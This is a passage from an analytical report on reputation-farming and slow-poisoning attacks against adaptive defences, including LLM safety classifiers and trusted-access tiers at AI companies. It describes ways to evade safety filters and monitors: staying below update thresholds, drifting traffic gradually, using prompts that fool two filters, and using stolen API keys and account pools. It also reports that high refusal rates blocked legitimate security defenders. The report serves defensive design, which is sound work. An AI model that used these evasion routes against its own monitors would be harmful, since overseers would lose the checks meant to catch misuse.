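Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation makes the process "hard to poison". They report no attempt to poison it, so this is a judgement about the design, though some features support it. In the backbone detector, the attacker's traffic went directly into the training data, whereas here users' messages mainly serve as patterns for new examples. Each version also starts again from the base model, so the team can completely withdraw a bad update. An attacker would have to get misleading examples past the person who confirms them and the later checks.

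A patient attacker might do better by never triggering an update. The automatic check forwards only groups of 30 or more, so an attacker could stay below that number by using a new type of harmful request sparingly. This follows from the published rule, but nobody has demonstrated it, and customers or the security team could still notice the requests. The system also learns only from single requests and exchanges, so it cannot learn the pattern of a decomposition attack spread over a conversation.

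A comparison in the same paper shows that automatic triggers can miss new threats. AdaptiveGuard, an earlier filter, retrains itself when incoming messages look unusual. Two new kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so they never triggered retraining, and the filter never learned to catch them.

### Adjusting thresholds without new labels

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a defence that adjusts to new traffic without human confirmation. It stores a sample of a filter's suspicion scores from normal traffic and compares it with the latest 100 or 200 scores. The gap between the two sets is the largest difference, at any cut-off, in the share of scores above it. For example, if 10% of the stored scores and 40% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the gap is at least 0.3. The system raises an alarm when the gap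 is larger than harmless traffic normally produces.

The alarm triggers an adjustment based on conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds so that a chosen share of answers is correct. For each message, the system lists the labels that seem plausible, which may be "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. It uses old messages with known labels to set the threshold, aiming to include the correct label 90% of the time. It declines to decide unless the list has exactly one label. After an alarm, it gives more weight to old messages that resemble the new traffic.

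The reweighting failed for three of the four filters tested. The system trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, then uses it to find which old messages resemble the new ones. With only 500 messages, each represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. All the old messages then seemed equally unlike the new ones and got the same minimum weight, so the system adjusted almost nothing and showed no sign that anything had gone wrong.

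For Llama Guard, the system included the correct label for only about 55% of a set of real jailbreak prompts. Reducing each message to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, the method behind the backbone detector, raised this to 89%. Leong tested this fix on only one kind of change in traffic. The test was also severe, because every calibration message was harmless and every later one was harmful. Still, the original failure demonstrates a weakness, and causing it did not require an understanding of the system.

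The alarm worked better. In 800 simulated runs, traffic switched suddenly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, and the alarm eventually went off in every run. But in 106 of them, it also went off before the switch or on a harmless comparison stream.

Leong tested slower attackers against the alarm, though not against the complete system. When harmful prompts made up a constant share of traffic, a window of 100 scores detected them in at least 80% of simulated runs only if that share was 20% or more. The window discards weak evidence before enough has accumulated. CUSUM, a method that instead keeps a running total of small excesses, could detect a share of 4%, after about 930 messages.

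CUSUM may not be practical. On more varied harmless traffic, it raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run but hardly more than usual in another, and Leong has not explained the difference. All of these percentages are also shares of total traffic. On a large service, one patient attacker would contribute far less than 4%, so neither method would be likely to detect the attack.

The alarm can also miss prompts that fool the filter, because it depends on the filter's own scores. Leong used 22 prompts with added text that made one filter rate them as safe, and the alarm based on that filter missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second filter that the attacker has not targeted is a more independent check. In a larger test, Llama Guard's scores differed enough from the first filter's to expose 37 of 49 such prompts. But an attacker with full access to two similar filters got 6 of 13 prompts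 past both, although both had originally flagged all 13.

For long-term use, Leong recommends updating the stored sample, because harmless traffic changes too. Updating it could make gradual poisoning possible again. Suppose the alarm requires a gap of 0.19, as in one of Leong's set-ups, and the operator replaces the sample every week. If the harmful share of traffic rises by five percentage points a week, the gap between one week and the next cannot exceed 0.05, apart from random variation. The alarm might not go off even after ten weeks, when half the traffic would be harmful. If the operator kept the original sample, the gap could pass 0.19 in the fourth week.

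This weakness is inferred from the design, because Leong did not test an updated sample against such an attacker, but the backbone detector failed in a similar way. The attacker would also need to account for a substantial share of all traffic, as with the web-request detector.

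## Looser limits for trusted accounts at AI companies

AI companies loosen their limits for customers they trust. A business with a long usage history can send a model more requests than a new account can, and a verified security professional can get help that the model refuses to others. Customers can earn this trust by behaving well, proving their identity or signing a contract. Reputation farming mainly threatens trust based on behaviour, but attackers have also stolen trusted accounts and opened thousands of new accounts.

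### Spending limits that rise with use

Programs send requests to a language model through an interface called an API, which bills them to an account. Anthropic and OpenAI sort API customers into usage tiers that cap monthly spending and requests per minute.

OpenAI sets a customer's tier by their total purchases. According to its *Rate limits*, $5 in purchases raises the monthly limit to $500, $100 raises it to $5,000, and $500 raises it to $200,000. An older rule, quoted by a user on OpenAI's forum in *Why is my OpenAI account not moving to Tier 2 automatically?*, required $50 in payments and a seven-day wait. The current rules list only purchases, so somebody who spends $500 can apparently reach the top tier on the first day.

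Anthropic's tiers depend more on behaviour. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that new organisations may start with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, which rise automatically as they build a usage history. The standard tiers then cap monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000. Customers cannot move up by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* An attacker could build this kind of trust by sending harmless requests and paying for them.

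An attacker who reached a higher tier would be able to send more requests. OpenAI states that a higher tier does not give a customer access to every model, and neither company lists fewer refusals in its tier rules. The extra volume would help someone who wants to resell access or collect millions of answers, but it would be of almost no use to someone with one dangerous question, who can ask it just as well from a new account.

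### Fewer refusals for security professionals

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. A model that refuses all such requests also blocks defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were facing high refusal rates. In one comparison in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the model refused to demonstrate a publicly known flaw under standard access but did so under trusted access. A defender may need such a demonstration to check that a fix works.

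Nearly 150 security leaders have also campaigned for access, asking the US government to reverse its limits on two of Anthropic's strongest models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Attackers already use AI without approval. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Defenders would struggle to keep up if their models refused to analyse malware.

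Both companies therefore relax their cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. OpenAI calls its access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Access tier | What earns it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity or business check, review of intended use | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
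| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Review of an organisation; closed to individual applicants | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity or business check, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | The same, plus evidence of a track record | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
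| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Detailed review together with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

Some restrictions still apply to approved accounts. OpenAI said in May that it would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier, and approval does not change its safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

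Monitoring also continues, though not equally for everyone. By default, Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data and have people review automated safety flags, but it exempts some organisations from data retention. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company might limit its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. Such limits seem sensible, because a monitor cannot connect a customer's requests over several months if nobody has kept them.

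### What a patient attacker could earn

Attackers cannot easily pass an identity check by building up a record of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to get a new verified identity after a ban.

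The check establishes who somebody is but reveals little about their intentions. It can also fail, as when OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton described Anthropic's earlier, single-tier verification as not very robust and reported still being able to produce malicious software after passing it. This is one person's experience, and Anthropic has since replaced that system.

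Anthropic's Red Team Access requires more than proof of identity, including some evidence of past behaviour. A small testing firm without one of the usual accreditations can apply if its business registration is at least a year old, it employs at least two certified testers, and it can show a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months. An attacker could meet the first condition by registering a company and waiting. The others would be much more expensive to meet because they would take real employees and probably real work. Anthropic does not guarantee approval even to firms that meet all the conditions.

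Real security work is weak evidence of honesty. Anthropic accepts a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability as proof from a testing firm, and it invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access. But one attacker in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

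Companies can get some access by contract that they could never earn automatically through good behaviour. OpenAI lets selected security firms use its advanced models on behalf of customers, but the firms may not pass the access on. Safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. OpenAI states that a commercial agreement does not guarantee Daybreak access.

Reputation farming could still help an attacker win such a contract, because companies consider a partner's reputation. Using an insider's access is quicker. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group did not have to build up trust with Anthropic, because the contractor already had it. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

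### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a program uses to identify its account. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as the account's owner, with the owner's usage limits. The thief is also harder to identify, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for roughly three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. In another case, a lone hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. The hacktivist rotated between keys, hid the requests among those of the keys' owners, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 targets.

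The hacktivist's method is a form of dilution in which the account's owner supplies the harmless requests, so the hacktivist does not have to. A stateful monitor could compare new requests with the account's history, but a company with hundreds of employees may already use a model for so many purposes that a new purpose does not stand out.

Anthropic's verification programme requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow API keys for this access at all. The seven-day rule would have cut three weeks of abuse to one at most, unless the thief could also steal the replacement key. This is a real possibility, because Anthropic's report describes malware that stayed on victims' computers and collected new login sessions after the old ones stopped working.

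Some attackers have tried to reach restricted models. A Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but all of them failed.

### Pools of thousands of accounts

A large enough supply of new accounts can replace a good reputation. The best evidence comes from illicit distillation, the covert collection of a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic attributes campaigns of this kind to several Chinese AI companies, which reached Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. Dividing the reported requests by the number of accounts shows how little each account had to do:

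| Company | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 requests a minute for the older Opus models that Alibaba targeted. The average Alibaba account sent fewer requests on the busiest day than that tier permits in one minute. No account had to earn a higher limit, and a request counter for each account would have shown little unusual activity.

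Anthropic's ban on a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts didn't stop Alibaba for long either, because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against the whole network. It uses account metadata to find the networks and classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It can also require the owner of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and bans the account if they don't.

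These checks work against cheap accounts, and accounts can cost very little. Okta, which sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, investigated Poison Claude, a service with 881 users that resold access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price. The service said it relied on accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gave new customers. A fraudster who can collect that credit profits from opening a new account, instead of having to pay an entry fee.

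Okta also contacted somebody selling a fraudulently created account at an AI video company for $40. The seller claimed that it was less likely to get shut down than a hacked account. The claim is plausible, but the seller had a history of cheating customers.

### Whether anyone has farmed an AI account

No published case seems to involve an attacker who behaved well on an AI account to earn looser limits and then misused them. The hacking and distillation cases in Anthropic's report involve stolen keys, fraudulent accounts or accounts whose earlier behaviour Anthropic does not describe.

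Attackers do prepare accounts on other services. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model automatically created accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later operations. It also ran fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the group then took over the verified session. Some propaganda operations used "account warmup", which usually means making a new account look ordinary before using it. Anthropic does not give details, but the accounts were probably on social media. Okta says one reason for creating fake accounts is to age them so that they look legitimate, but again gives no specific AI case.

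The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An investigator sees months of ordinary requests and then some harmful ones, a pattern that a planned attack, a stolen key or an honest employee who turned to crime can all produce. Lenders have the same difficulty when they record bust-out fraud as ordinary unpaid debt. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample. Any company also has a commercial reason not to disclose that a customer it vetted was a criminal.

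The access programmes are also very new. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, and Anthropic introduced its current tiers after publishing its threat report. A testing company registered that February to qualify for Red Team Access would still be less than a year old.

Patient attackers may also be rare because attacking right away has worked well enough. Stealing a key can take only hours, and the distillers could get millions of answers from accounts with no reputation. That could change as companies make keys expire sooner and treat new accounts more strictly. With its Fable 5.1 model, for example, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. If older accounts can still do this, they are more useful to a distiller than new ones, and distillers would have a reason to open accounts early and let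 them age.

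## Which design choices resist trust-building attacks

Adaptive defences differ widely in what an attacker must do before they relax, and in whether anything still limits the damage afterwards. Someone planning to distill an AI model can open accounts early and let them age with almost no effort or expense, whereas Jia Tan did 28 months of useful work to gain the trust of XZ Utils' maintainer.

| Defence | What relaxes | What the attacker supplies | Time needed | What limited the damage | Evidence |
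|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and scan counters | The count of failures resets | Attempts spread over time, accounts or addresses | Days to weeks | A second login factor; a scan test without a clock | Incidents, one experiment |
| Backbone traffic detector | Weekly relearning of normal traffic | Extra traffic, growing 5% a week | Three weeks for a 50% chance of evasion | Medians in place of variance | Experiment with simulated attacks |
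| Web-request detector | The average of recent requests moves | About 5% to 15% of all requests | A few times the length of the window | A limit on the attacker's share of the data | Proof, checked by experiment |
| Latency reports and industrial sensors | The reference follows small changes | Slightly false reports from machines the attacker controls | Hours on PlanetLab | Lower alarm thresholds; fixed limits | Experiments |
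| Trust scores and software maintainers | A score, or a maintainer's caution | Honest sales or useful code | Minutes in simulations, 28 months for XZ Utils | Trust that falls fast; for XZ Utils, a chance discovery | Proofs about models, simulations, incidents |
| Credit limits | The limit rises with repayment | Punctual payments under an invented name | Several months | Little before the arrests | Incidents |
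| Language-model monitors | Old queries drop out; filters retrain | Harmless-looking parts and harmless filler | 10 to 400 queries in one test | Keeping the most suspicious queries | Experiments |
| Trusted AI accounts | Usage limits and refusals loosen | Stolen keys or thousands of new accounts | Hours for a stolen key | Account bans, but only briefly | Incidents, none with farmed trust |

The most effective measures, such as a second login factor and a limit on the attacker's share of the data, work equally well no matter how long the calm has lasted. Longer windows and slower-growing credit limits mostly make the attacker wait longer.

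The table's evidence on what limited the damage is weakest for the real incidents, because nobody can rerun a real attack against a better design. The web-request proof is the strongest evidence in the table, but it covers only one simple detector and assumes that honest traffic doesn't change.

### When the attack pays

A trust-building attack pays when

p × G > C + N.

G is what the attacker gains by exploiting trust, and p is the chance of getting it. C is the cost of earning that trust. N is the price of a new identity, which the attacker needs because the old one is usually worthless after the attack.

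The seller who spent €98 on a good record and then charged €2,000 for a laptop that never shipped committed a fraud that is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 4.9% and a new account is free. An entry fee of €200 raises that threshold to 14.9%. If the marketplace capped the undelivered goods a seller could owe buyers at €25, the fraud would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, provided that the first complaint closed the account and honest sales could not raise the cap.

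| Design | Effect on the condition | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of trust | Raises C | Cheap upkeep and patience |
| A record that takes real goods, money or work | Raises C | Accomplices, fake reviews, AI agents |
| Identity checks and entry fees | Raise N | Stolen or borrowed accounts |
| Exposure cap | Lowers G | Many accounts at once |
| Trust that falls fast after harm | Lowers G for repeated harm | One large strike |
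| Random checks | Lower p for repeated harm | One large strike |
| Longer memory of suspicious actions | Lowers p | Dilution, fresh accounts |
| A reference the attacker cannot write to | Lowers p | Harm that looks normal even to an independent check |

An attacker who steals a trusted account's API key avoids part of the effort of an attack, because C and N shrink to what the theft requires. Identity checks at sign-up and slower growth of trust then do very little. Caps and random checks still work because they apply to whoever is using the account.

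Some attackers also have so much to gain that no realistic cost would deter them. If a backdoor in widely used software is worth $10 million to a government, and two years of a programmer's work cost $500,000, the government needs only a 5% chance of success to break even. A project that required enough work from new contributors to deter the government would lose its honest volunteers long before that point. It has to limit what a trusted contributor can do alone, or improve its chance of detecting an attack.

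### Factories that relax by written rule

For decades, factories have followed written rules for relaxing their checks. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from each batch and accepts or refuses the whole batch based on the result. Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* traces the international standard to a US military one. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has rules for switching between levels of inspection. These rules protect the buyer if quality gets worse and reward a producer with fewer inspections if quality stays good.

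SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these triggers:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced inspection | A switching score, which rewards a run of good lots, reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to no further sampling | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

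According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, the US military version had a simpler rule, relaxing inspection after ten lots in a row without a rejection. Under both standards, a producer loses reduced inspection much faster than it earns it. Kang and Wu built the same asymmetry into their trust score for video peers.

Reduced inspection still checks some items, but a bad lot is more likely to pass. Suppose the sample shrinks from 80 items to 32, and a single defective item in it fails the lot. A lot with 2% defective items then passes 52% of the time instead of 20%.

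The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer accepts some lots without inspecting them. The final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), allows this once the ten preceding lots have met its criteria and both the producer and the product have qualified. The buyer must still inspect two lots in five, chosen at random. A single bad lot therefore has a 60% chance of going uninspected, but the chance that five bad lots all go uninspected is only 8%.

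### A floor under random checks

The two-in-five rule is a random-check floor, meaning a minimum share of actions that somebody always inspects, however calm things have been. If a check always recognises harm, the chance that every harmful action escapes depends only on the number of harmful actions and the share of actions checked:

| Harmful actions | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
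| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

A 5% floor will probably catch an attacker who needs 60 harmful actions, such as a reseller of stolen access, but it hardly affects an attacker who needs only one.

If the minimum checking rate is a fixed share of all actions, adding harmless actions does not help an attacker's harmful ones escape checks, because each harmful action is still just as likely to be checked. But if a team reviews 50 cases a day regardless of volume, an attacker has a reason to flood it with harmless ones.

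Reviewers also have to recognise the harm in what they check. If they notice only half of the harmful actions they look at, the probability that 20 such actions all escape rises from 0.36 to 0.60. Checking single requests would achieve very little against a decomposition attack, and the defender would do better to pick accounts at random and read their whole history.

The break-even condition shows how high the floor has to be. An attacker who continues until caught gets away with (1 − f)/f harmful actions on average, where f is the share checked. At 5% that is 19. If each action is worth g to the attacker, the attack loses money once

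f > g / (g + C + N).

Suppose a trusted account costs $400 to build and replace. If each harmful action is worth $10 to the attacker, a floor of 2.5% on the share of actions checked is enough. At $1,000 per action, the defender would have to check more than 71% of actions, and it would be cheaper to cap what a single action can do.

### A relaxing rule with a proven limit

Acceptance sampling also shows that a defence can relax and still limit an attacker who knows its rules. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge for goods that come off a production line one at a time. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction of the units. The inspector goes back to checking every unit as soon as a check finds a defect.

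Dodge had calculated the largest share of defective units that could get through in the long run, assuming a stable production process. A sensible attacker would violate that assumption by delivering good units while the inspector checks everything and bad ones afterwards. Lieberman proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) that Dodge's inspection plan guarantees a limit even without the assumption, though a different one. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, derived limits for several variants, including one in which the inspector checks each unit independently with the same probability. White (1965) developed a general method for calculating the worst case for a large family of such plans.

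For the variant with independent checks, the worst case is easy to work out. Suppose the inspector relaxes after i good units in a row and then checks 5%. The attacker supplies i good units and then only bad ones, of which 19 get through on average before a check finds the twentieth. The share of bad units that get through is therefore 19/(i + 20). A longer clean run lowers this share but means more work with honest producers, who also make the occasional bad unit:

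| Clean run required | Bad units an attacker can get through | Units inspected if an honest producer makes one bad unit in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.6% | 51% |

Requiring 1,000 good units instead of 100 cuts the attacker's share to about an eighth and roughly doubles the work. Raising the requirement to 3,000 adds far more work for a much smaller further reduction in that share.

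An attacker gains little by taking a new identity under this plan, because a newcomer starts under full inspection, just like someone who has been caught. However, the plan limits only the share of bad units, not how much harm each one does. A buyer can accept one bad unit in 50 if it is a faulty light bulb, but not if it is a backdoor.

### Caps for harm that happens once

An exposure cap is the better defence when one action could be catastrophic, because it does not depend on noticing the attack in time. The defender should base the cap on how much it could bear to lose if its most trusted account turned hostile, rather than on the attacker's likely profit, because an attacker who gains very little may still cause enormous damage.

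A cap also has to cover everything an actor can do at once, including through other accounts or lenders. A cap that rises automatically with good behaviour is itself a defence that relaxes, so any increase should depend on something the attacker cannot get by waiting, such as verification or a second person's approval.

Some harms are all-or-nothing, such as a backdoor in a release of XZ Utils. The defender can check every action that could cause such a harm, whoever carries it out. Automatically comparing each XZ Utils package with the public code would probably have exposed the part of the backdoor that existed only in the packages. ISO's draft applies a similar principle by tolerating far fewer of the most serious faults than minor ones.

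### Why checks should be unpredictable

Random checks are expensive, so a defender usually has only a limited number of them. Inspection games are mathematical models of how to use these checks against somebody who is watching. The model in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) has an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods, and an opponent who sees each inspection and decides in every period whether to cheat. The inspector can catch cheating only by inspecting in the period when it happens, and the game ends when the opponent is caught. One application is arms control, where the cheating might be a series of thefts of nuclear material.

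Suppose an inspector can make one visit in three months, and a cheat gains as much from one successful violation as they would lose by getting caught. If the inspector always comes in January, the cheat waits until February and always succeeds. The inspector's best strategy is to choose the month at random, with a 25% chance each for January and February and 50% for March. March gets more because an early visit leaves the later months unguarded. The cheat's average gain is then at most half that of a certain success.

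In this model, the inspector's best probability of inspecting in each period depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector does not need to know how many violations have already succeeded. A period without an inspection looks the same whether or not somebody cheated, so calm is no reason to relax. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward and inspections never miss cheating or raise false alarms.

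von Stengel also studied an inspector who announces the random schedule and keeps to it. The opponent then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and cheats in every later period, or as often as it had planned to. This is the same pattern as a bust-out fraud, so a defender should avoid letting anyone see that the checks have run out.

One way to avoid that is to give every period the same chance of a check, so that the checks never run out. Whether this is better depends on the penalty. These are the average numbers of successful violations over ten weeks, with the opponent free to cheat every week:

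| Penalty for getting caught | Exactly two inspections, best random schedule | 20% chance of inspection every week |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends, nothing more | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Also four times the gain from one violation | 1.2 | 0, since cheating no longer pays |

With the higher penalty, a violation under the weekly lottery has an 80% chance of gaining one unit and a 20% chance of losing four, which averages zero, and waiting does not improve the odds. That leaves the cheat indifferent, so a real inspector would want to check slightly more often. If a cheat who is caught loses only a free account, the first row is more realistic and the lottery performs worse. A minimum rate of random checks therefore works much better when new identities are hard to get.

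### Defenders that relax in a simulation

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) simulates defenders that relax in quiet periods. In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server, over 100 steps. A player gains 1 point for each step they hold it, loses 2 points for seizing or resetting it, and loses 1 point for checking who holds it. Neither side automatically sees the other's moves.

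The relaxing defender resets the server at a regular interval, which it shortens by up to half when it finds that it has lost control and lengthens again when the attacker is passive. Another defender acts at random, and becomes more likely to reset the server the longer it has gone without doing so. These are some of the defenders' average scores:

| Defender | Against a slow, random attacker | Against an attacker that checks every 8 steps | Against a very fast attacker that retaliates |
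|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxes to one reset every 8 steps | 27.8 | 21.2 | −43.2 |
| Relaxes to one reset every 4 steps | 21.6 | 16.6 | −95.4 |
| Acts at random | 23.1 | 23.8 | −21.8 |
| Checks every 8 steps, resets if needed | 13.4 | 18.6 | −36.8 |

The relaxing defenders did well against slow attackers and lost heavily to the fast one. Those losses seem to come mainly from responding to every move of an aggressive attacker, not from relaxing. Resetting the server every second step takes 100 points off a defender's score over the game, close to the 95 that the four-step version lost. A defender that did nothing could not have scored below zero.

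The random rule was the best fixed rule overall, averaging 13.8 against five types of attacker. Defenders that Cadet and colleagues trained against the same five averaged up to 31. When the penalty for a check was only a twentieth of the penalty for a reset, relaxing the checks had little benefit, and the best fixed rule was to check at every step and reset the server as soon as control was lost.

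The simulation is weak evidence about trust-building attacks because none of its attackers behaved well to make the defender relax. Every defender that relaxed still reset the server at its slowest interval, so the simulation did not test a defender that stops resetting altogether.

### The case for relaxing

A safety system that never relaxes is expensive to staff. A service with one million actions a day that inspected 5% of them would inspect 50,000. At five minutes each, that is more than 4,000 hours of work a day. Factories face the same problem on a smaller scale, and Vandenbemden expects skip-lot inspection to save resources and reduce costs.

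If a defence is designed never to relax, the people who deal with its false alarms may loosen it by hand, as the maintainers of detection rules did with their exclusions. A written rule that relaxes the defence to a known minimum is safer than loosening it by hand, because the rule also specifies when to tighten it again.

Honest people bear some of the burden too, and they get no benefit from good conduct. Producers under permanent full inspection would also have one less reason to improve quality, which is part of the argument for ISO's switching rules.

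Whether a system should relax depends partly on how common attackers are. In the earlier credit example, raising everyone's limit is profitable as long as fewer than 2.1% of customers are fraudsters. But higher limits also attract fraudsters, which can raise that share. A lender that looks only at last year's fraud rate may therefore raise limits just as the attack becomes profitable.

Relaxing checks is still right when a trusted actor can do only limited harm at once, the defender would notice repeated harm, and a new identity costs more than the attacker could gain before getting caught. A shop can safely stop checking every delivery from a light bulb supplier if it still opens some boxes at random. Relaxing is also reasonable when nobody can exploit the calm, as with a machine whose parts wear out naturally and whose sensors an attacker cannot reach. For a software release that will run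 on most of the world's servers, a contributor's good record may justify speeding up the review, but not skipping it.
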